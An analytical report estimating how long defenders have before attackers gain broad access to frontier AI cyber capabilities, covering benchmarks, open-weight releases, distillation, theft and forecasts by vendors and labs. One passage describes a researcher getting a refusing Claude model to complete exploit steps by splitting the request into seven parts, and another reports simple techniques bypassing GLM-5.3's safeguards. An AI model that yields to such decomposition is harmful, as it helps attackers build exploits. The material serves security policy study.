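# How long before attackers gain broad access to frontier AI cyber capabilities: estimating the defenders' window

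## What the window is and when its clocks start and stop

Some AI models can find security flaws in software and write code to exploit them. In 2026, a few of the most capable ones, known as frontier models, became so good at this that their developers withheld them from the public and gave them to selected users, mostly people who defend computer systems. The defenders' window is the period in which this restriction helps, from a capability's first appearance in a restricted model until attackers gain broad access to its equal. People usually estimate it in months. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* reports that the security company estimated in May 2026 that organizations had three to five months before attackers broadly gained the cyber capabilities of frontier models.

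It is hard to say what would make that estimate true or false, partly because the company's wording varies. In Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), the company's product chief, Lee Klarich, gave the same three to five months, but as the time before AI-driven exploits "start to become the new norm". Entrepreneur's *Companies Only Have 3-5 Months to Outpace AI-Driven Cyberattacks* took him to mean that such attacks would become routine. Attackers could have a tool for months before attacks with it are routine, so the estimate could be right about access but wrong about routine attacks.

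### Flaws, exploits and models

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw to make the system do what the attacker wants. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be most of the work. For example, an attacker who has found a bug that crashes a program, and wants to run commands on the machine, still has to turn the crash into control of the program's memory and then get past any defences around the program. The think tank IAPS estimates in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that a sophisticated exploit takes days or weeks of human labour. Attackers also chain flaws together. Klarich told Axios that some of the flaws the new models found in his company's products might not have merited disclosure alone and became serious only in combination.

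Who can use a model depends largely on whether its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, refuse requests and ban users. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights weakens safeguards, the measures that limit misuse. Monitoring and bans require control over access, which the developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has an effect after publication, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

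A model also needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, context and repeated attempts. Klarich told Axios that Palo Alto Networks spent a lot of time building one and still saw a false-positive rate that averaged about 30% and varied widely with the context its researchers supplied. So an attacker who gets the same model doesn't automatically get the same results.

### Mythos Preview and the size of the jump

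Most estimates of the window use one model, Claude Mythos Preview, as their reference point. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced it on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to a group of large technology companies and about 40 other organizations. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the access programme, credits the model with finding thousands of severe flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

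Earlier models could also find flaws, but they were much worse at building exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two new benchmarks. ExploitBench consists of 41 already patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable build and the patch that fixes it, and must progress through 16 capabilities, from triggering the bug to arbitrary code execution, which means running any code it likes in the engine's process. With the standard harness, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with that harness, though one succeeded on two flaws with a proprietary harness. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, a two-hour limit and some standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits of the intended flaw,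 while Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, produced 15. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic and ran the Claude models themselves, but ExploitBench's academic developers checked the transcripts and results on their benchmark.

AISI tested something closer to a whole attack. Its cyber range "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

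The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the linear trend since early 2025. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had called its equal, was about three months ahead. The dispute arose partly because some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a saved state from partway through its development), which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the older benchmarks were also so nearly solved that they could no longer separate the two models.

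The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that high-severity and critical vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and a search on that scale might have found many of the same flaws with older models. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, got one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives from Mythos Preview. According to the startup AISLE, certain small open models can also recognize some of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer model's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

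The seven months are how far ahead of the old trend the model arrived, which doesn't directly measure how long attackers must wait. On that trend, a model this good at exploits would have been due around November 2026. IAPS also estimates that adversaries will reach the Mythos level in November, but it uses a different seven months, the estimated gap between Chinese and American models in general ability. The match is a coincidence, and either figure could change without the other.

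### Four choices behind every estimate

Anyone estimating the length of the window has to decide which capability to measure, when the clock starts, who must have access, and what event stops the clock. Published estimates often leave one or more of these unstated.

The window's end date can depend heavily on which capability is chosen. If it is finding flaws, and AISLE is right about small open models, part of the window had closed before Anthropic announced anything. Exploit building and network attacks can also give different end dates. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, a network attack range, once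 in ten attempts. It achieved code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, where the most capable models averaged 20. The window would therefore end in late July, less than four months after the announcement, if the Mythos level is defined as being able to finish that range, but would remain open if it is defined by browser exploits.

Even on a fixed test, the level a follower must match can change, because "Mythos Preview" refers to more than one checkpoint. AISI later received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the earlier rate, and completed a second range that the earlier version had failed. A follower could match the model in AISI's first report and still fall well short of the one in its second.

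The convenient start date is 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Anthropic said at the time that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, and it existed inside the company before that. Counting from internal completion would lengthen any window by at least those weeks. General release can't be the starting point, because Anthropic said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Forecasts add another starting point, the day someone makes them. Palo Alto Networks' forecast of three to five months ran from 13 May, which puts its end between mid-August and mid-October. Measured from the April announcement, the same forecast gives a window of a little over four to a little over six months.

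The definition of the window also depends on whose access counts. A foreign intelligence service might have an equivalent model while criminal groups have none, for instance if a state's own laboratory builds one and never publishes it. IAPS's November date concerns adversaries of this kind, so it could prove right even if no ransomware gang benefits. Broad access means that many attackers, including criminals without state backing, can use the capability without effective safeguards. A capable open-weight model comes closest to providing such access, and price is a weak barrier. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at The Last Ones with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, cost about $46.

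### One start, three end points

The fourth choice is which event ends the window. Take 7 April 2026 as the start, and suppose first that the window ends when anyone can download a comparable model. The leading candidate is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The company announced it on 14 August and acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If the two weeks ran from the announcement, the weights became available around the end of August, and the window lasted a little under five months.

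That figure holds only if GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. But Barry, using Epoch AI's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview, so by this measure GLM-5.3 did not end the window.

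If the window ends when attackers use such capabilities, the estimate is about five months. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, told the security news site CyberScoop five months after the April announcement that it was "starting to see the early waves of this threat in the wild". This estimate is close to the one from GLM-5.3's release, but it rests on different and, for this purpose, weaker evidence. Unit 42's warning also covered ordinary AI agents that had been on sale all along, so an attack of the kind it described could have happened without Mythos-level capabilities.

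If the window closes when attacks become routine, it had already lasted more than five months and was still open in late summer. More than three months after the May forecast, Palo Alto Networks' researchers were telling Cybersecurity Dive that their expectations were about to be realized. Even then, early waves of attacks would not mean that attacks had become routine.

People can use the same events and correct dates and still describe the window as "under five months", "about five months" or "more than five months and counting". Those who accept Kimi K3's single completed run can say "under four months".

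### Two other delays that share the name

Press reports and commentary also use "window" for delays specific to a single flaw. For example, the law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote after AISI's first test that Mythos shortens the window between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. This claim is about the speed of attacks, and it would hold for anyone who has the model, whether the defenders' window is open or closed.

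The speed of exploit development is usually measured from a vulnerability's public disclosure to a working exploit. IAPS cites an average of 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours as of April 2026. Most of that drop came before Mythos Preview existed, so it can't be a sign that the window that opened in April was closing.

The patch gap is the delay between the publication of a fix and defenders installing it on the machines that need it. In a survey cited by IAPS, only 15% of organizations that run industrial control systems installed patches at least monthly, and in most sectors the interval was three months or longer. Hospitals and utilities often can't take systems offline to update them.

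The patch gap uses up part of the window. Suppose the window lasts five months, and a vendor uses a restricted model to find a flaw in the third month and publishes a fix in the fourth. A water utility that patches every quarter may still be running the flawed version when attackers get an equivalent model. The attackers would not need the model to find the flaw, because the published fix shows where it was. ExploitBench supplies the same materials, an old version and its patch, and Mythos Preview turned them into full code execution about half the time.

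## Reasoning from the routes by which capability reaches attackers

An analyst can estimate the window by listing the routes by which attackers could get a capability equal to the restricted model's, judging how soon each could open, and taking the earliest. This method requires no test scores or record of attacks. Attackers need only one route, so the window lasts min(T₁, T₂, …) months, where each T is the number of months until a particular route opens.

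This works only if every route leads to the same outcome. A spy agency that steals a model and keeps it to itself doesn't give attackers broad access, so counting that theft as an opened route can make the estimated window much too short.

### Rival developers

The most obvious route is for another developer to train an equally capable model and publish its weights. Attackers then get broad access within a day, but the developer must first reach the capability and then decide to release the weights.

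Chinese developers have had commercial reasons to give models away. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that they first published weights to get adoption, attention and feedback, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, a shortage of chips makes the strategy more attractive. Once the weights are public, hosting companies elsewhere can run the model on their own hardware, so the developer reaches users it could not have served itself. Lambert adds that catching up costs less than pushing the frontier. He also notes that Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source the same week Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.

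Publishing a model's weights doesn't let every attacker run it on their own computer. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is far too many for an ordinary computer, so most attackers would have to rent hardware or buy access from someone who has it.

A rival could also sell access to an equally capable model and do little to prevent misuse. This can happen before the model's weights are published. Kimi K3 was available from 16 July, eleven days before its weights were due to be released, and UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with exploit development. But a company that sells access can still see requests and close accounts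 if it wants to.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but they can also distill a competitor's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. By its account, the developers went through resellers, who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. The developers sent huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one skill, such as coding, then either trained on the answers or used them to build practice tasks for their own models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly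 half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so copying can start almost as soon as a model goes on sale.

How much of this happened is disputed. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, while calling distillation widespread in both countries. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a publicly available Anthropic model, to build Kimi K3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's.

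Even a successful distillation campaign leaves most of the work of training a model undone. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that distillation is mainly used early in training, when the developer gives the model perhaps a million worked examples to imitate. The developer then goes through a long process of filtering data and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards success. Reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of the final performance, so Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to. He also doubts that Fable 5 came out early enough for its outputs to have helped train Kimi K3.

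The ability to build exploits may be especially hard to copy. Outsiders can't distil a restricted model directly because they can't query it. They can learn from it only through related public models, and Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests to those. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as a reason why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot worked harder on ordinary coding than on exploits.

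Distillation shortens the time until a rival has an equal model to publish or sell. Attackers gain nothing from it directly, so it is better treated as speeding up those two routes than as a separate route.

### Theft, misuse and cheaper substitutes

Thieves could copy the restricted model's weights. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) lists competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. They would not need to catch up with the developer, because they would have the original model, possibly before it was announced. But anyone able to steal from a frontier laboratory has good reasons to keep quiet about it, because publishing the weights would arm others and reveal the theft. Theft leads to broad access only if the thief passes the model on or loses control of it.

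Attackers can also misuse models already on sale. UK AISI and CAISI report that by July 2026 four publicly released closed-weight models had finished The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. For their tests, they switched off the system-level safeguards of American closed-weight models. Ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards on, so the delay here depends on how well the safeguards work. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, the security researcher Niels Provos describes getting partway round them. He had found a flaw and asked a Claude model for a working exploit so he could judge the flaw's severity before reporting it. The model refused, but when he split the job into seven steps and asked for them one by one, it completed two before refusing again. The second step was enough to show that an attacker could defeat address randomization, a standard defence that hides where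 things sit in memory.

Attackers can also build a better harness around a weaker model. The claim that they don't have to wait at all rests on this route and is tested against the evidence below. Finally, falling costs can give more people access to an old capability even if nobody invents, steals or leaks anything.

### Combining the routes

Suppose an analyst assigns each route a probability p of having opened by month t. If the routes are independent, the chance that all of them are still closed is the product of the separate chances that each is closed, and so:

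P(at least one has opened by month t) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The probabilities in this example are invented. By month six, there is a 50% chance that a rival has published an equally capable model, a 20% chance that a rival is selling one with weak safeguards, and a 10% chance that a stolen copy is circulating widely. The chance that all three routes are still closed is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the chance that at least one has opened is 64%.

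Someone who watched only for open-weight releases would have estimated 50%. If each route has a constant monthly chance of opening until it opens, the probability of access reaches 50% at six months through open-weight releases alone, but at about four months when all three routes are counted. A constant chance is unrealistic for a new model, which takes time to train, but adding a route can never make the estimated window longer.

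Real routes are unlikely to be independent. The company that sells a weakly safeguarded model may later publish it, as Moonshot did, and successful distillation would make both more likely. Uncertainty about the general pace of AI also correlates the routes. Suppose rivals' progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and the three probabilities are 80%, 35% and 18% if it is fast and 20%, 5% and 2% if it is slow. The averages are still 50%, 20% and 10%, but the chance that at least one route has opened is now 57%, because the openings are concentrated in the fast case.

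| How the three invented routes relate | Chance that at least one has opened by month six |
|---|---|
| Weak-safeguard sales and theft lead to access only in cases where a rival also publishes | 50% |
| Weak-safeguard sales occur only where a rival also publishes; theft is independent | 55% |
| All three depend on whether progress is fast or slow | 57% |
| All three are independent | 64% |
| No two ever happen together | 80% |

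The last row is more plausible than it looks because, for instance, attackers have little reason to buy a stolen model once a free one is available. The three inputs alone therefore only narrow the answer to between 50% and 80%. A more precise estimate requires a judgement about how the routes affect each other, which published estimates rarely include.

### Why old capabilities spread while leaders gain new ones

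The chance that some rival has caught up rises with time partly because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard dataset, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues attribute the falling cost to better hardware, which provides more computation per dollar, and better algorithms, which produce a better model from the same computation.

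This improvement has an access effect, which lowers the cost of a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which raises the performance a given budget can buy. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both with a dangerous "Capability X" and three groups: large developers, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals. Large developers reach Capability X first, followed by the companies and eventually individuals as the cost falls. But large developers keep improving their models in the meantime, so by the time individuals can train a model with Capability X, the large developers have considerably stronger ones.

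So the leaders stay ahead, but Capability X still spreads. Pilz and colleagues hope that leaders can use their stronger models for defence, for example to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They expect this to work less well where attack is inherently easier than defence, or where performance approaches a ceiling and the leaders have little advantage left.

Their basic model assumes constant budgets, equal access to new methods, and actors who use only the models they train themselves. They then relax all three assumptions. Leaders raise their spending and keep their methods secret, which slows others down. Publication, sale and theft let people skip training altogether, and this matters most for the defenders' window. A ransomware gang needs no training budget of its own if one developer can afford to train a model and is willing to publish it, so the relevant budget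 is that of the least-funded developer willing to publish.

A rough calculation suggests that cheaper training alone can't explain how quickly open-weight models follow the frontier. Pilz and colleagues cite hardware whose performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and image-recognition algorithms whose computing needs halved every nine months. Together these would halve the cost of a fixed capability about every six and a half months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then match the leader's capability almost 22 months later. AISI puts the lag of open-weight models in cyber tests at four to seven months, according to The Decoder, and the Chinese companies behind the best of them have raised orders of magnitude less money than their American rivals, according to Interconnects. Money raised is a poor proxy for the cost of one training run, and language models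 may have become cheaper faster than image classifiers did. Still, distillation, published methods, and the lower cost of following someone else could explain much of the gap between 22 months and seven.

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period". They want developers to tell governments early what their models can do and to be very reluctant to publish weights, because publication ends the period immediately and permanently.

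### A buffer to be used

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner considers what policy can realistically aim for given the same falling costs. A policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on the largest training runs, which stay rare and expensive, while one aimed at a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid, has to cover more people every year. She estimates that something that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

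Toner asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Nuclear technology didn't develop that way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that made enforcement at least somewhat workable. Toner thinks that trying to indefinitely prevent a fixed AI capability from spreading would be invasive and ineffective. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

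Toner therefore treats the interval as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI capabilities into widely used defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how to recover from major attacks. She offers these as sketches and says she is not an expert in the field.

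Her buffer opens when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it, so it differs slightly from the defenders' window. Better forecasting lengthens the buffer without delaying attackers. She doesn't want to abandon restrictions, though. She values the practice of keeping frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, as long as somebody uses the time. Anthropic gave a similar reason for restricting Mythos Preview, saying that defenders could begin securing the most important systems before similar models became broadly available.

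Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short or the necessary changes too hard. She adds that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. That would leave no buffer, and some security researchers think roughly this has happened.

### Whether attackers have to wait

In APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026), Provos tells defenders to assume that attackers already have "parity on capability". He bases this on IronCurtain, a harness he built and published. One AI agent coordinates the investigation. It reads only a running journal of the work, never the target's source code, and decides which specialized agent to send in next. Those agents form a hypothesis about a flaw and test it by running code. Each starts with a clean context and reads the state of the work from files, so a long investigation doesn't overflow the model's memory.

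Provos tested an early version of the harness on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased, which was in code he had committed himself in 1998. The harness identified the bug with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and he then steered Opus 4.6 by hand to a working crash. The more important result came from GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, which investigated a widely used library without manual steering and found a previously unreported 18-year-old flaw. Investigations cost between $30 and $150 with both the Claude models and GLM-5.1. A much smaller model couldn't run the workflow, so some minimum ability is still necessary.

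In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's Fort tested smaller, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on the functions containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that has 3.6 billion active parameters and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model recovered the full chain of reasoning. When Fort later supplied the patched FreeBSD function, most of the models still reported a vulnerability at least once in three runs. A model that did this across a whole codebase would overwhelm its user with false alarms, which is partly why Fort thinks the system around the model matters more than the model.

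Finding a known flaw in supplied code is much easier than discovering it in the first place. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a former penetration tester, notes that Fort told the models in his OpenBSD prompt to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is where the bug occurs. The security company Semgrep removed the hints and asked models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to find vulnerabilities, giving them the right files and a set of tools. None found either flaw. Fort had acknowledged that his tests did not measure end-to-end discovery.

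That reply works against the small-model experiment but less well against the broader claim about harnesses. AISLE later ran its full system on FreeBSD, after Anthropic had finished scanning it, and found three more vulnerabilities. AISLE sells this system, which uses a range of models, so the result doesn't establish that open-weight models are enough. Provos's run with GLM-5.1 is better evidence of that, because nobody had told the model where in the library to look, though it involved only one flaw.

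Attacks also require more than finding bugs. The cleanest comparison comes from the network company Cloudflare, which ran Mythos Preview and other frontier models in the same harness. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (Bourzikas, 2026) reports that the other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but tended to stop after describing a bug, without working out whether an attacker could exploit it. Mythos Preview could chain several minor bugs into one working exploit. Bourzikas gives no counts, but the pattern agrees with Kimi K3's failure on ExploitBench.

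Cloudflare's harness splits the search into many narrow tasks, runs about fifty agents at once, and has a separate agent try to disprove each finding. This improves coverage and reduces false alarms, but it doesn't supply the step at which the other models failed. Specialists, at least, can build such a system quickly. Cloudflare took about six weeks to get from a first experiment to a scanner that could cover 128 code repositories.

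The harness route was probably open for finding flaws when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If its probability at month zero is near 100%, the product in the formula is close to zero whatever the probabilities for the other routes. But the evidence from spring and summer 2026 suggests that a better harness was not enough for building chained exploits, and that attackers would have to wait for a better model.

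### Use that nobody can watch

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that the comparison with Mythos Preview misses the larger change. He says the risk of exposure used to hold attackers back. They could open fake accounts and talk a closed model into helping, but the developer kept logs that could reveal an operation's methods, goals and targets if anyone discovered it later. An attacker who runs GLM-5.2 on private hardware leaves no such record with a developer.

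The hardware is within reach of an organized group. Saxe says the model runs on eight H200s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and that compressed versions will need less hardware. Groups that can't run it themselves could buy access, and he expects a black market in hosted models and harnesses like those for malware and stolen passwords. Such a market would make the models' size much less of an obstacle.

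Saxe compares GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5, which he credits with making long, largely autonomous coding work practical in November 2025. If GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 in June 2026, the window for this lower level of capability lasted about seven months and closed while most people were watching the Mythos level. GLM-5.2 did not equal Mythos Preview, but Saxe's case doesn't require it to. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI on The Last Ones, it reached step 11 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

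Saxe's argument is weakest on how much the logs deterred attackers. He infers the deterrence from attackers' limited use of AI agents up to then, which could have other explanations, such as lack of skill or the continued success of older methods. A reader of his post asked why criminals had not adopted DeepSeek's V4 models, which were also open-weight and already powerful, and guessed that large models are hard to deploy. If so, attackers could have used powerful models privately before GLM-5.2, but few made the effort.

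Saxe and Toner both expect capabilities to spread, but Toner would keep frontier models private for a while, whereas Saxe wants defenders and their suppliers to get the best models quickly, even if some attackers also get access. The developer of a closed model can at least see the attackers who use it. The more weight one gives to that visibility, the less benefit one sees in restricting the strongest closed model.

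### Causes without rates

Listing the routes helps in deciding what to do, because each has its own remedy. Tighter security makes theft less likely, and stricter account checks make distillation harder, but neither stops a rival from training its own model and publishing it. The list also shows which news should change an estimate. For example, a report that a Chinese laboratory has decided to keep its next model closed should lengthen the estimated window, even though no test score has changed.

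But the list doesn't supply the probabilities. Pilz and colleagues put no dates on the stages at which Capability X spreads, and they describe their curves as conceptual. Toner calls her diagram rough. Provos measured what an investigation costs, but not how many attackers are running them. There may never be a usable rate for theft, since successful thieves stay quiet and each laboratory's defences are different. An analyst can also leave out a route, which makes the estimated window too long.

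Later events won't easily show which input probabilities were right, either. If an open-weight model of equal capability appears in month five, that is consistent with both a 30% and a 70% forecast that one would appear by month six. In the invented example, changing the probability of publication from 50% to 30% lowers the combined figure from 64% to 50%, and changing it to 70% raises the combined figure to 78%. An analyst who has only the list of routes can't tell which of these probabilities to use.

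## Expert judgement: the estimates of vendors, laboratories and governments

Most people who have published an estimate in months used their judgement to decide how likely each route to access was. Between April and July 2026, about a dozen companies, executives and officials estimated how soon others would match Mythos Preview or how soon attackers would benefit. Their estimates imply dates from August 2026 to around the end of 2027. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because they were estimating the dates of different events.

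### Palo Alto Networks' changing forecast

Palo Alto Networks began testing Mythos Preview on 7 April, as a launch partner in Anthropic's access programme. Ten days later, Klarich wrote for the company: "Within six months, advanced AI models with deep cybersecurity capabilities will become commonplace." He expected similar advances at other large laboratories and in Chinese and open-source models, and expected attackers to find ways round the safeguards. He did not say when attackers would be using such models, or explain why he chose six months.

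On 7 May, Palo Alto Networks wrote in *A New Era of Security* (2026) that "we predicted a six-month window before attackers gained access". It added that the timeline had since accelerated significantly, but gave no new number. The company's April forecast had also been six months, but for such models becoming commonplace rather than for attackers gaining access. These events could happen at different times. For instance, five laboratories could sell such models behind safeguards that keep attackers out, or one model could leak to attackers while such models are still rare.

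In a post on 13 May, Palo Alto Networks gave a new estimate of three to five months before AI-driven exploits would start to become the norm. This is a third event, distinct from those in the earlier estimates. In the same post, Klarich wrote that the company intended to fix every flaw it found before advanced AI became widely available to adversaries, and this wording is closer to how Axios reported the estimate. He may have meant the same thing by all these phrases.

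By dates alone, the revision is smaller than it looks. Six months from 17 April is 17 October, and the new range, given on 13 May, runs from 13 August to 13 October, so only its lower end is much earlier. If the original six months ran from the launch of Mythos Preview, as the 7 May post implies, they ended on 7 October, and the new range extends six days past that date. But the first forecast was about when the tools would become common, and the second was about when attacks would become routine, which usually happens later. If Klarich meant that difference literally, his view had changed a lot, because he now expected the later event at an earlier date.

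In the meantime, the company had finished a first scan of more than 130 products and published 26 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, where it normally published fewer than five a month. Klarich also told Axios that the models produced working exploits more than 70% of the time in internal tests. These results are evidence of the models' capability, but they give little indication of when others will have one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed to him about as powerful as Anthropic's model, which is more relevant to timing because it meant that a second developer had already reached that level. The post doesn't connect this with the three-to-five-month estimate.

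Some months later, CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* gave a fourth version, reporting that the company's threat researchers had estimated in April that attackers would have the same capabilities within a year. The one-year figure is the reporter's paraphrase of a briefing by Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, and the unit may have made an estimate separate from Klarich's. Rubin also said that early waves of the threat were appearing after five months, which is surprisingly soon if the forecast was a year but about as expected if it was six months.

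### Anthropic's figures

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it cited the rate of AI progress and wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", but it gave no number. Its executives soon gave more specific estimates, which differed from one another.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said on 13 April that Mythos was "not a special model". Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) quotes him as expecting similar systems from other companies in a few months, and Chinese open-weight models with these capabilities "a year to a year and a half later". "Later" could mean after the day he spoke, which would put the open-weight models between April and October 2027, or after the other companies' systems, which would add a few months. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reported the remark as "within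 a year and a half", which removes the ambiguity but omits the lower bound of a year.

Three weeks later the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less relaxed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* reports that he gave organizations six to 12 months before Chinese models equalled Mythos, though the headline includes only the lower figure. At the same event, according to Fortune (2026), he said that an earlier Anthropic model had found about 20 vulnerabilities in Firefox three months before, and that Mythos had now found almost 300. That is evidence of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but Chinese developers could be following at a quite different speed.

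On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic used the same range for a different event. It expected that within six to 12 months many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models, which they could release without safeguards. A company that has such a model may also keep it private. Amodei's range, given four weeks earlier, ran from November 2026 to May 2027. Because the new range was just as long, its dates were later, from December 2026 to June 2027.

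Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gave an estimate of seven to 10 months in a keynote on 24 June. Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026) reports this figure in two forms. In one, advanced cyber capabilities could reach open-weight models within the next seven to 10 months, which means between late January and late April 2027. In the other, open-weight models currently trail closed ones by seven to 10 months. Counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, that lag would put an equally capable open-weight model between early November 2026 and early February 2027, about eleven weeks sooner. A lag is counted from when the leading model appears, so an estimate of the time remaining will be too long unless it subtracts the time that has already passed.

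In his abstract for the talk, Clinton (2026) estimated that software would ship without security bugs in two to five years, because every development pipeline would run a Mythos-class model. Even if open-weight models arrived as late as April 2027 and this lasting advantage for defenders as early as June 2028, attackers would have the capability for fourteen months before defenders were safe from it. Clinton's thesis also depends on nobody leaking the weights, which would mean that "the advantage inverts overnight."

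### Six months, again and again

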